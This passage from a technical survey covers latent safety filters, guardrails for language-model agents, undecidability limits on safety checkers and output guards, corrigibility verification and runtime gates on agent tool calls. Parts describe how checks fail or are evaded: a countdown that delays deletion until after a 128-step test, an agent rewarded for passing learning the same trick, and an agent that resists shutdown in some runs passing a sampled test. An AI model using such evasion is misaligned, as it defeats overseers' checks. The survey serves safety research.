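Kim and colleagues corrected the camera-only filter with *conformal calibration*, which uses known cases, here 50 recorded spills, to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases of the same kind below a chosen level. Both calibrated filters let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials, close to the target of 12%. The camera-only filter achieved this by blocking most pours, whether or not the bottle was full. It let the robot pour from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter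 with touch.

Sometimes no threshold can help, because the encoder has dropped information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole on a short track, with an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and rotation but drops the cart's position. If the pole is upright and still, a cart at rest stays where it is, while a cart that is already rolling eventually leaves the track. The latent states are identical in both cases, so no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can tell them apart. The world model's prediction error doesn't help either, because the pole moves exactly as predicted.

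They prove that every possible latent certificate can fail for a system with a hidden quantity that never affects the latent state, grows over time, and can make the true state worse without limit. If the hidden quantity stays within bounds, a filter can allow for it with a safety margin. The better remedy is to change what the encoder receives or keeps. For example, in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) found that a humanoid robot had the fewest collisions when its filter combined a camera with a laser scanner.

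### How much caution a representation forces

The empty bottle shows that a filter can compensate for a poor representation by refusing safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this cost from recorded actions, each with a label for whether it turned out safe. They sort the records into cells, so that each cell holds similar actions taken in similar latent states. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe ones only by refusing the safe ones too. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that this affects:

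overlap = (safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe one) / (all safe actions)

A filter of this kind that accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse every action in a mixed cell, so it refuses at least this share of the safe actions. In the photograph example, suppose the records contain one attempt each to keep speed 0, 1 and 2, all with one free cell left. The encoder puts all three attempts in the same cell, so the overlap is 100%. An encoder that also encoded the speed could put them in separate cells and reduce the overlap to zero.

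The experiment used a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block stands in a random place, and only the camera images show where. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The team compared three designs:

- a classifier that uses the planner's own latent states
- a world model trained on the safety labels as well as on prediction, whose latent states the classifier uses
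- a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, alongside an unchanged planner

They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block that it accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent states | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent states | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
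| A separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%.

The planner's encoder had not kept the information about the block. The team simulated 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent states distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter on the separate encoder got 86% right. A world model is trained to predict its own next latent state, and it can do this well even if its latent states leave out an obstacle.

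The table also shows that a calibrated filter can still fail on a rare kind of unsafe action. All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the first accepted 15% of the unsafe actions that the block caused. These actions were too rare to affect the average much, so a developer who checked only the calibrated rate would not notice that the filter cannot detect the block.

The overlap is a lower limit only for filters that make one decision per cell. A trained classifier can separate actions within a cell, which is why the refusal rate was only 30% when the overlap was 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size, falling to 84–86% for the planner's encoder when there are twice as many groups of latent states. It is therefore more useful for comparing representations than for predicting how often a filter will refuse. So far, the comparison covers one maze and one world model.

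### Predictions outside the training data

Even if a representation keeps everything that matters, the predictor may be wrong about what happens next. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. For example, the filter trained on Skittles bags worked on bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from stiffer M&M's bags, which were *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data.

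Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car driving towards a forbidden area that the training data barely cover. In the world model's predictions, a car that enters this area jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on these predictions would treat driving into the area as harmless.

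Their filter, UNISafe, treats ignorance as a kind of failure. They train several predictors on the same data from different random starting points. The predictors tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. The disagreement *u* becomes part of the state, and the margin function becomes

min( ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) )

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is now negative both in known failures and wherever the predictors disagree too much. Because the value function looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help drifting into unfamiliar territory.

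In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%, and UNISafe overrode the robot about five times as often as the ordinary filter did. When a real robot replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought down a Jenga tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter.

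Seo and colleagues calibrate ε on familiar data because nobody can collect examples of everything the model has never seen. This ensures that the filter rarely mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous, unfamiliar transitions pass as familiar. They therefore claim a statistical assurance only for this component, not for the whole system.

Predictors trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors' disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed with UNISafe running.

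After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures its prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder derives from the new image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest value of V that it can find within that radius. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered away in time.

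They prove a limit on the share of time steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius, for runs similar to those used in calibration. This guarantee doesn't cover crashes, and it depends on the encoder. For the cart, the predicted and observed latent states match perfectly all the way to the edge of the track, so the radius would stay small.

### Wrong failure labels

The labels define the failure set, so mistakes in them change what the filter guards against. In the rice experiment, a spill counted as a failure only if more than five grains fell out. That threshold is harmless for rice but would not be for pills. In the maze experiment, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian trained all their encoders on labels that did not count collisions during the push itself, then tested them on corrected labels.

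Letting the user supply the failure set is one way to correct it after training. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user shows the robot an image of what it should avoid, such as objects in one corner of a table. A filter then treats every sufficiently similar latent state as a failure. The similarity threshold is calibrated on labelled pairs of images so that the filter recognises new matching pairs with a chosen probability.

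Agrawal and colleagues assume that the value function's errors are small and apply the same threshold to it, but the calibration does not cover those errors. A picture may also be ambiguous, since a user who shows a cup in the corner may want to protect the cup, the corner, or both.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues carry latent safety filters over to language-model agents. The latent state *z* now encodes the recent history of the agent's observations and actions, for example everything in its context window. A decoder D maps *z* to the state of the world it represents. The agent's maximal safe set is

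Ω = { *z* : some policy keeps D(*z*) outside the failure set now and for ever }

If the same text fits several states of the world, all of them must stay outside the failure set. For example, if a shopping assistant's context does not mention that the rent is due tomorrow, the same conversation fits a user who can afford a new coat and one who cannot, just as the photograph fits a slow car and a fast one.

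A guardrail that only refuses actions cannot steer an agent out of danger. Pandya and colleagues therefore train a monitor and a fallback policy together in ReGuard, a version of Meta's Llama with a billion parameters. In a simulator, ReGuard learns to score each action by how far the agent would stay from failure if the best possible actions followed. If the agent's proposed action scores too low, ReGuard replaces it with the highest-scoring one. ReGuard can protect different agents without access to their weights.

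In the main experiment, a language model steers a simulated car after reading a description of its position and the nearby obstacles. When ReGuard chose every action itself, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A policy with access to the true state reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five general-purpose models without special training, failed in 59.4%.

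The team also trained a conventional guardrail on the same task to predict whether the next action would cause a crash and, if so, stop the simulation. This prevented crashes, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a competent recovery policy barely helped, because the alarm came when a crash was one step away and often unavoidable. The guardrail had learned the first definition of a safe action in the car-and-wall example, which covers only immediate harm. ReGuard does better because its monitor learns how much time its fallback needs.

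In a shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items from a cart to bring its total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, GPT-4o without special training also succeeded with seven, and the untrained small model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the three systems.

ReGuard can also work by advising a person. In a third test, another language model played the driver, and ReGuard's warnings cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this tested only how well it persuaded the driver. A second simulated driver responded only to advice that seemed urgent. ReGuard stressed the danger to this driver and put its instruction in capitals, and failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The failure set contained only collisions and leaving the road, so training would not have discouraged a false alarm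 that prevented either.

ReGuard's monitor is far from sound. It recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed to prevent an accident. Training also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. This is feasible for collisions and shopping totals, but Pandya and colleagues call it an open challenge in many other areas where agents work.

### What the guarantee covers

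Even if training succeeds and the value function is exact for the learned model, V(*z*) ≥ 0 guarantees only that there is a policy under which the predictor never leads to a latent state that the classifier labels as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove what else is necessary for a guarantee about the physical system. They choose one reference state for each latent state and require that the filter's margin never overstates the true margin there. Then

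true margin ≥ filter's margin − D(*z*)

where D(*z*) is the furthest that the true margin can fall below the reference state's among all reachable states with the same *z*. Errors in the world model can also push the filter's margin down to −*L*γ/α. Here γ is the largest prediction error, *L* is how steeply the margin changes with *z*, and α is how fast the filter lets the margin shrink. A designer has to build both amounts into the filter as a reserve.

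In one of their examples, the true margin is 1 − *x* − 0.5*y*, and the encoder keeps *x* but drops *y*. The filter uses 1 − *x*, so at *x* = 0.5 its margin is 0.5. If *y* never exceeds 0.8, the true margin is at least 0.1 and the system is safe. If *y* rises above 1, the system has failed while the filter's margin is still 0.5. To find the right reserve, the designer needs a limit on *y*, which the filter does not receive. For a bag of sweets or a conversation, perhaps nobody knows which variables the encoder has dropped.

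Calibration on real outcomes limits the real-world average share of unsafe actions that a filter accepts, but only in situations like those in the calibration data. Like the sampled certificates for learned filters, it gives little assurance in the situations that a system seeks out. In the maze, the calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% limit does not cover the actions that the planner proposes.

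## What no algorithm can decide about safe actions

The filters described so far check one short movement at a time. A language-model agent can write and run a program, and that single action keeps having effects for as long as the program runs. Suppose the agent writes a script to reorganise a company's files, and the only unsafe outcome is deleting the customer database. Running the script is safe only if it will never delete the database, however long it runs.

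A checker that reads a script before it runs has advantages over a filter on camera images, because the code describes the action completely and the failure is a single, exactly defined operation. Even so, no checker can be right about every script. This follows from computability theory, the mathematical study of which questions algorithms can answer.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose some algorithm D always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program G that takes any program's text as input and uses D to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. G runs forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no.

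Now suppose G receives its own text as input. If D predicts that G will stop, G runs forever, and if D predicts that G will run forever, G stops. D is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

Half of the problem is still solvable, because if a program stops, we can find out by running it. The set of programs that stop is therefore *confirmable*, meaning that an algorithm eventually recognises every member, though it may run for ever on non-members. The set of programs that never stop is not confirmable, because if it were, we could run the recognisers for both sets side by side until one responded. The halting problem would then be *decidable*, that is, an algorithm could settle every case.

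In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its safe set. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length. The original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore proves a version for the sequence of actions a program performs.

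### A computation followed by a forbidden act

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program causes harm. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, with no effect on the outside world, and then does something harmful if that run ends. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

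*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians have found no counterexample up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so watching the program run that far would reveal no violation. To certify the program as safe, a checker would have to prove the conjecture. A proof would clear this program, but similar programs can be built from other open conjectures of the same form.

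Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square number is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

### What finite evidence can confirm

A checker might do better if it had unlimited time and could leave some programs without a verdict. Pérez-Acle studies such checkers and requires every verdict to rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. The problem then splits into two questions, whose answers depend on the rule: can a checker eventually confirm every violation, and can it eventually confirm every case of compliance?

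| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A checker can easily confirm that a program violates a prohibition by running it until the forbidden operation occurs. The number of steps this took is proof of the violation. But a run of harmless steps, however long, does not prove that the next step will be harmless.

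To check the confidentiality rule, an observer compares two runs of the program, one for each secret. Matching outputs so far do not show that later outputs will match. Publishing different values in the two runs proves a leak. But if a program leaks by publishing something in one run and nothing in the other, no finite evidence can prove it, because the other run may only be slow. Finite evidence also cannot confirm or refute the rule about answering requests, since a missing answer may still come and an answer to one request does not show that the next will be answered.

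Pérez-Acle also characterises the rules that a checker can confirm. Such a rule must concern visible behaviour, and some finite record of events must show that the program complies, whatever it does later. A machine must also be able to list the records that show compliance. For example, "The program publishes a signed statement before it acts" meets these conditions, but "The program never deletes the database" does not. A rule-writer can therefore make some requirements checkable by rephrasing them as things a program has to do. This has limited use for preventing harm, since a program can publish its statement and then delete the database.

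If some programs satisfy a rule about visible behaviour and others break it, no algorithm can confirm both every case of compliance and every violation. This is because a program that never does anything visible must either satisfy or break the rule, and in either case a checker cannot distinguish it from a program that has done nothing visible yet.

### The safe program that a sound checker omits

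A sound checker never certifies an unsafe program, so by these results it must fail to certify some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a safe program. The method uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can contain a procedure for reconstructing its own text. Programs that print their own source code are a familiar example.

Let A be any sound checker for the rule "never delete the database". The program *q* works as follows:

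1. It reconstructs its own text.
2. It searches through all possible pieces of evidence for one that A would accept as proof that *q* is safe.
3. If it finds one, it deletes the database.

If A certified *q*, then *q* would eventually find the evidence and delete the database, and A would have certified an unsafe program. A is sound, so this cannot happen. The search therefore never succeeds, *q* never deletes anything, and *q* is a safe program that A does not certify.

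The text of *q* consists of A's code and a fixed amount of extra code for the search. A checker of *n* bits therefore fails to certify a safe program of about *n* bits. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple sound checkers, whose code ranged from 64 to 409 characters. The extra code was under 950 characters each time. None of the checkers certified its *q*, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

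An engineer who is sure that A is sound can follow this argument, conclude that *q* is safe and add it to the list of permitted programs. But the extended checker omits another safe program, built the same way from its own code. This can be repeated indefinitely, so every sound checker for this rule omits infinitely many safe programs. The program *q* does no useful work, but a programmer could attach the same search to the end of a useful script, and A could not certify that script either.

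### Guards on a language model's output

Most guardrails for language models inspect text rather than programs. Amer, Kinczel and Long define a *guard* as an algorithm that receives a prompt and the model's output, then passes or blocks the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce every finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can tell, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

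If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain string. They can try all combinations of prompts and random choices until the model produces that string, which must eventually happen because the model can produce every string. They then apply the guard to the result. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so no perfect guard can exist for an undecidable policy, even if the guard is itself a language model.

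By the theorem, whether a policy has a perfect guard depends on what it bans. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, so a perfect guard exists for it. Bans on programs that perform a harmful action and on false statements of arithmetic are undecidable. Every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

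Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that do harm through their reader, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly as written, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

Real language models stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous table listing whether each output is permitted. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct the correct table for every maximum length. The theorem also doesn't determine how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. However a model's outputs are distributed, a guard could pass a large finite set of permitted outputs and block everything else. This guard would never pass a forbidden output, and it could block permitted ones as rarely as the designer liked,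 but finding out which outputs belong in the set is difficult.

These results concern judgements made in advance. A gate does not have to predict what a program will do if it intercepts each operation as the running program reaches it.

### Agents that someone has modified

The program being checked may also be the agent itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that is *corrigible*, meaning it lets people shut it down or correct it. The agent is designed to put this ahead of its task and to pass the same priorities on to any agents it creates. But an attacker could overwrite those priorities, and people would then need to check an agent whose code could be anything.

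Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof builds an agent that does nothing while it runs some program P internally and misbehaves only if P stops. Even a verifier that could consult the results of an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, could not assess every agent that can consult the same results.

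*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the argument to agents that modify their own code, using self-referring programs like *q* to show limits on whether an agent can verify a proposed modification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers leaving verification to a more capable supervisor, and argues that the same obstacle returns at each level because somebody must verify the supervisor too.

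Nayebi's remedy is to check only a limited number of steps, H. The verifier uses a simulator of the agent and its environment to run H steps many times and estimate how often a violation occurs. If H grows at most polynomially with the length of the agent's and environment's description, so does the checking time. The developer can also add random noise to the results, so that the verifier learns whether the agent passed without seeing its weights or its users' data.

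This makes checking tractable, but the test in Nayebi's proof is weaker than the stated result, which is about agents with no chance of a violation within H steps. An agent passes the test if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below a quarter, so one that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter test needs more runs. Even without the noise, the verifier needs about 6,900 runs to have a 99.9% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs. More runs would not catch an agent that behaves well until step H + 1, because the test only covers the first H steps.

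### Particular programs

Many press reports took Alfonseca and colleagues' paper to mean that nobody can build a safe advanced AI system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (CSER, 2021). The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers need to understand the particular program they are working on. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also formally verified particular programs, including an operating system.

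Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligent machine would not belong to one. They assume it must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input, because people would want it to solve problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and that solving hard problems does not seem to require running them.

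CSER is right that the theorem does not prove containment impossible, although the paper's title suggests it does. The theorem leaves open whether a given system is safe and whether someone can prove it. But the assumption that looked strange in 2021 now describes a common situation. Coding agents write programs in languages that can express any computation, and whoever runs the checker does not choose which programs the agents submit. The practical solution is for the checker to accept only programs in a form it can analyze.

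### Finite machines

Another objection is that real computers are finite. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it has not performed the forbidden operation after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it repeats itself forever. A checker can therefore settle every case by running the program for 2ᵐ steps.

A program with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and going through them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker cannot always reach the answer sooner by reading the code, even if the rule covers only the first T steps of a program.

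The proof uses another self-referring program, which runs the checker on its own text with the budget T. If the verdict is "safe", the program performs the forbidden operation, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps is therefore wrong. So a checker that is always right must run for about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor that depends on how efficiently one program can simulate another. Running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the operation does no damage, would take about as long.

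Pérez-Acle tested this with eight checkers and budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing an opposing program of a few hundred characters for each combination. The checker that simulated the whole budget was right every time, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the budget, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that rejected everything.

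Memory has a similar limit. A checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory needs roughly *m* bits or more, apart from an allowance for the length of its own code. Melo and colleagues conclude that in practice, verifying a computer takes a larger computer, which would need a still larger one to verify it.

A fast checker can be sound if it sometimes declines to certify a safe program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* describes this choice for finite systems as a trilemma, in which a verifier must give up soundness, completeness or tractability. Control engineers face a similar choice because checking safe sets for linear systems is computationally hard.

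### How rare the hard cases are

The programs in these proofs are unusual, and a checker might rarely encounter one by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and compared short test runs with the true answers, excluding programs whose true answer was unknown. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation within the first few steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 8-step tests missed 30.2%, 16-step tests missed 2.9%, and 32-step tests missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, 64-step tests missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

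For the confidentiality rule, by contrast, longer tests stopped missing leaks but still rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, no matter how long the tests ran. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one run is always ahead of the other when the test stops.

The experiment is reassuring about accidents, but it provides little evidence about code from a capable agent, because such an agent does not choose its instructions at random. An attacker who knows that the test lasts 128 steps can add a countdown that delays the deletion until step 129. An agent in training may discover the same trick if it is rewarded for passing the test. Even the opposing programs from the proofs are short, and anyone with a copy of the checker can generate them automatically.

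### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues would avoid the problem by changing what developers build. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is impractical because a prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴¹.

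Checking each output as it appears is easier. Melo and colleagues describe a judge, a program that approves or rejects outputs, and a default output, approved by the judge, that replaces anything it rejects. The combined system therefore never releases an output that the judge would reject. This is a safety filter with a fixed fallback action, and the difficulty is now in building the judge. The judge has to be an algorithm that always finishes, so by Amer and colleagues' theorem it can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is decidable, at least for a model that can produce every string.

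The preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains why the guarantee can fail for agents, which run the model in a loop. Each call to the language model ends after a fixed number of tokens, but the agent may keep calling it until it produces a particular output, which it may never do. A judge that approves each output separately also has not approved their combined effect.

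Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest about 32 possible final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but at a billion steps per second that would take about 38 million years, so a usable limit has to be far lower.

Halting does not make a system safe, since a script can delete a database and then halt. A step limit only ensures that a verifier could discover the deletion, and if the limit is low enough, the verifier can do so by running the script in a sandbox.

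They also recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, joined by operations that preserve those properties. This process can produce infinitely many safe systems, each with a proof of its safety. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

### Sets between the obligatory and the permitted

A useful checker does not have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that it must admit from the much larger set that it may admit. For the office assistant, the obligatory programs might be the scripts that the company needs for its daily work. The permitted programs are all those that never delete the database. Write O for the obligatory set and P for the permitted set. The checker then needs a set A with

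O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A contains every obligatory program and nothing forbidden. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the checker may keep some programs waiting for ever, it is enough for A to be confirmable.

For example, let O consist of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of them are safe, and a checker can recognise them from their text, so A can equal O. If the company instead insists that the checker admit every safe program, then O = P, and the earlier results show that no suitable A exists. The designer can therefore make progress by asking which programs the agent needs. In the terms used for robots and cars, A is an inner approximation of the safe action set that must also include everything obligatory.

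The Linux operating system, for example, has a feature called eBPF that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the system, where a faulty program could do serious damage. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. A programmer whose harmless program is rejected can try to rewrite it in a form that passes.

In another scheme, called *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the checker only has to verify the proof. This moves the work of proving safety to the program's author, though some safe programs will always lack a proof that the checker accepts.

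Ethereum, a network that runs programs submitted by its users, instead gives every transaction a budget of computation, measured in units called gas. A checker then has to determine only whether a program will do something within its budget, not whether it will ever do it, and this is decidable. But the theorem about time budgets implies that an exact checker cannot always answer much faster than by running the program until the gas runs out.

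How many safe programs a simple set rejects depends on the rule and on the size of the programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite models, where an algorithm can determine exactly which ones comply. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 never perform the forbidden operation. The simplest decidable set admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, so it rejects safe models that contain the operation but never reach it. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the simplest set admits only models that publish nothing, and the share of compliant models it admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

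These losses come from the crudeness of the sets, not from undecidability, and better checks can reduce them. In a separate test on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle used sound methods that also checked how the programs run, for example whether they halt or return to an earlier state. These methods settled 98.2% of the programs without error for the prohibition, but only 42.6% of the programs whose true answer was known for confidentiality.

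## Which rules a gate on an agent's actions can enforce

A *gate* is a safety filter between an agent and its tools that allows or blocks each tool call just before it takes effect. No checker can tell for every script whether it will ever delete the customer database, but a gate doesn't have to predict this. If the office assistant's script runs harmlessly for a year and then makes a call to delete the database, the gate only has to block that call.

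This works only if the gate can determine what a call will do. The effect is obvious when an agent calls a tool that deletes tables, but a call to a general shell tool contains commands that may start another program, which the gate then has to assess before it runs. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from uploading a copy of a server list unless it has rewritten the copy since making it. The gate can enforce this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but only approximately if the agent works through a shell.

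Even when every call has a clear effect, there are rules that no gate can enforce.

### Violations that show in a finite history

A *history* is the sequence of actions that have taken effect so far. A finite history is *bad* under a rule if no continuation of it could satisfy that rule, and *good* otherwise. A rule is a *safety property* if every endless history that breaks it begins with a bad history.

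The rule "Send nothing after the user revokes access" is a safety property, because once the agent sends something after that point, no later action can undo the violation. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment could still be confirmed later.

Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a running program enforces exactly the safety properties. As *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) recounts, Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that monitors enforce more properties if they can also hold actions back and insert new ones. A gate on an agent fits neither description, because the agent carries on after a block and nobody can take back a sent email.

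### Ray's theorem

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts these results to agents. The gate receives the history, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of factual questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. For the theorem, those answers are always correct. The gate has to meet two requirements:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the rule.
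- If everything the agent proposes complies with the rule, the gate changes nothing.

Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can tell good histories from bad ones. (The rule must also be one that some history satisfies.)

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate adds each proposed action to the history and blocks the action if the resulting history is bad. The history therefore stays good, and the gate never blocks a compliant agent, because every beginning of a compliant history is good.

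For the other half, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless history breaks it even though every finite beginning of that history is also the beginning of a compliant one. If an agent proposes the actions of this history one by one, the gate must allow each action because a compliant history could still follow. The gate therefore allows the whole history, and the rule is broken. With the payment rule, the gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation may follow, but the agent never sends one.

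A designer can often replace a rule that a gate cannot enforce with a stricter one that it can. For example, if the original rule lets an agent pay first and confirm afterwards, the designer can require confirmation before every payment. A gate can enforce this stricter rule because it is a safety property. The stricter rule is an inner approximation of the original, since it allows only some of what the original allowed.

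The theorem depends on blocking being harmless. In Ray's model, a blocked call adds nothing to the history, so a good history stays good and the gate needs no fallback policy. Blocking isn't always harmless for the grid car, which keeps rolling if a filter rejects every command. Some rules for software agents have the same problem. For example, a rule that a company must report a data breach within 72 hours is a safety property, because it is broken at a definite moment. But a gate can't enforce it by blocking calls, because the deadline still passes.

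### An assistant that sends emails and payments

Ray's main example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money for its user. The table adds the confirmation rule to its three policies.

| Rule | Safety property? | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay a recipient more than a fixed amount per day | Yes | A total for each recipient and day, and a clock it can trust |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Yes | A record of whether the user has revoked access |
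| Confirm every payment eventually | No | Nothing would be enough |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | Yes | A reliable way to recognise personal data |

Suppose the cap is $100 and the assistant has already paid a recipient $60 today. The gate blocks another payment of $70 but allows one of $40. It needs only the running total, however many payments came before.

The total has to cover every agent acting for the user. If the assistant delegates work to a second agent with its own gate and its own total, each agent can pay the same recipient $60. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for combining permissions when agents delegate work. An agent that receives delegated work can use only the tools that both sets of permissions allow, its budget can only shrink, and any requirement for human approval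 still applies. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

A designer may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for instance to find a rule that can never block anything. Ray shows that no algorithm can do this for every rule that uses two counters that can go up and down, because two such counters can simulate any computer program. An algorithm exists if the counters only go up and the rules compare each one with a fixed limit. Spending caps and revocation both fit this form.

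### Judges that make mistakes

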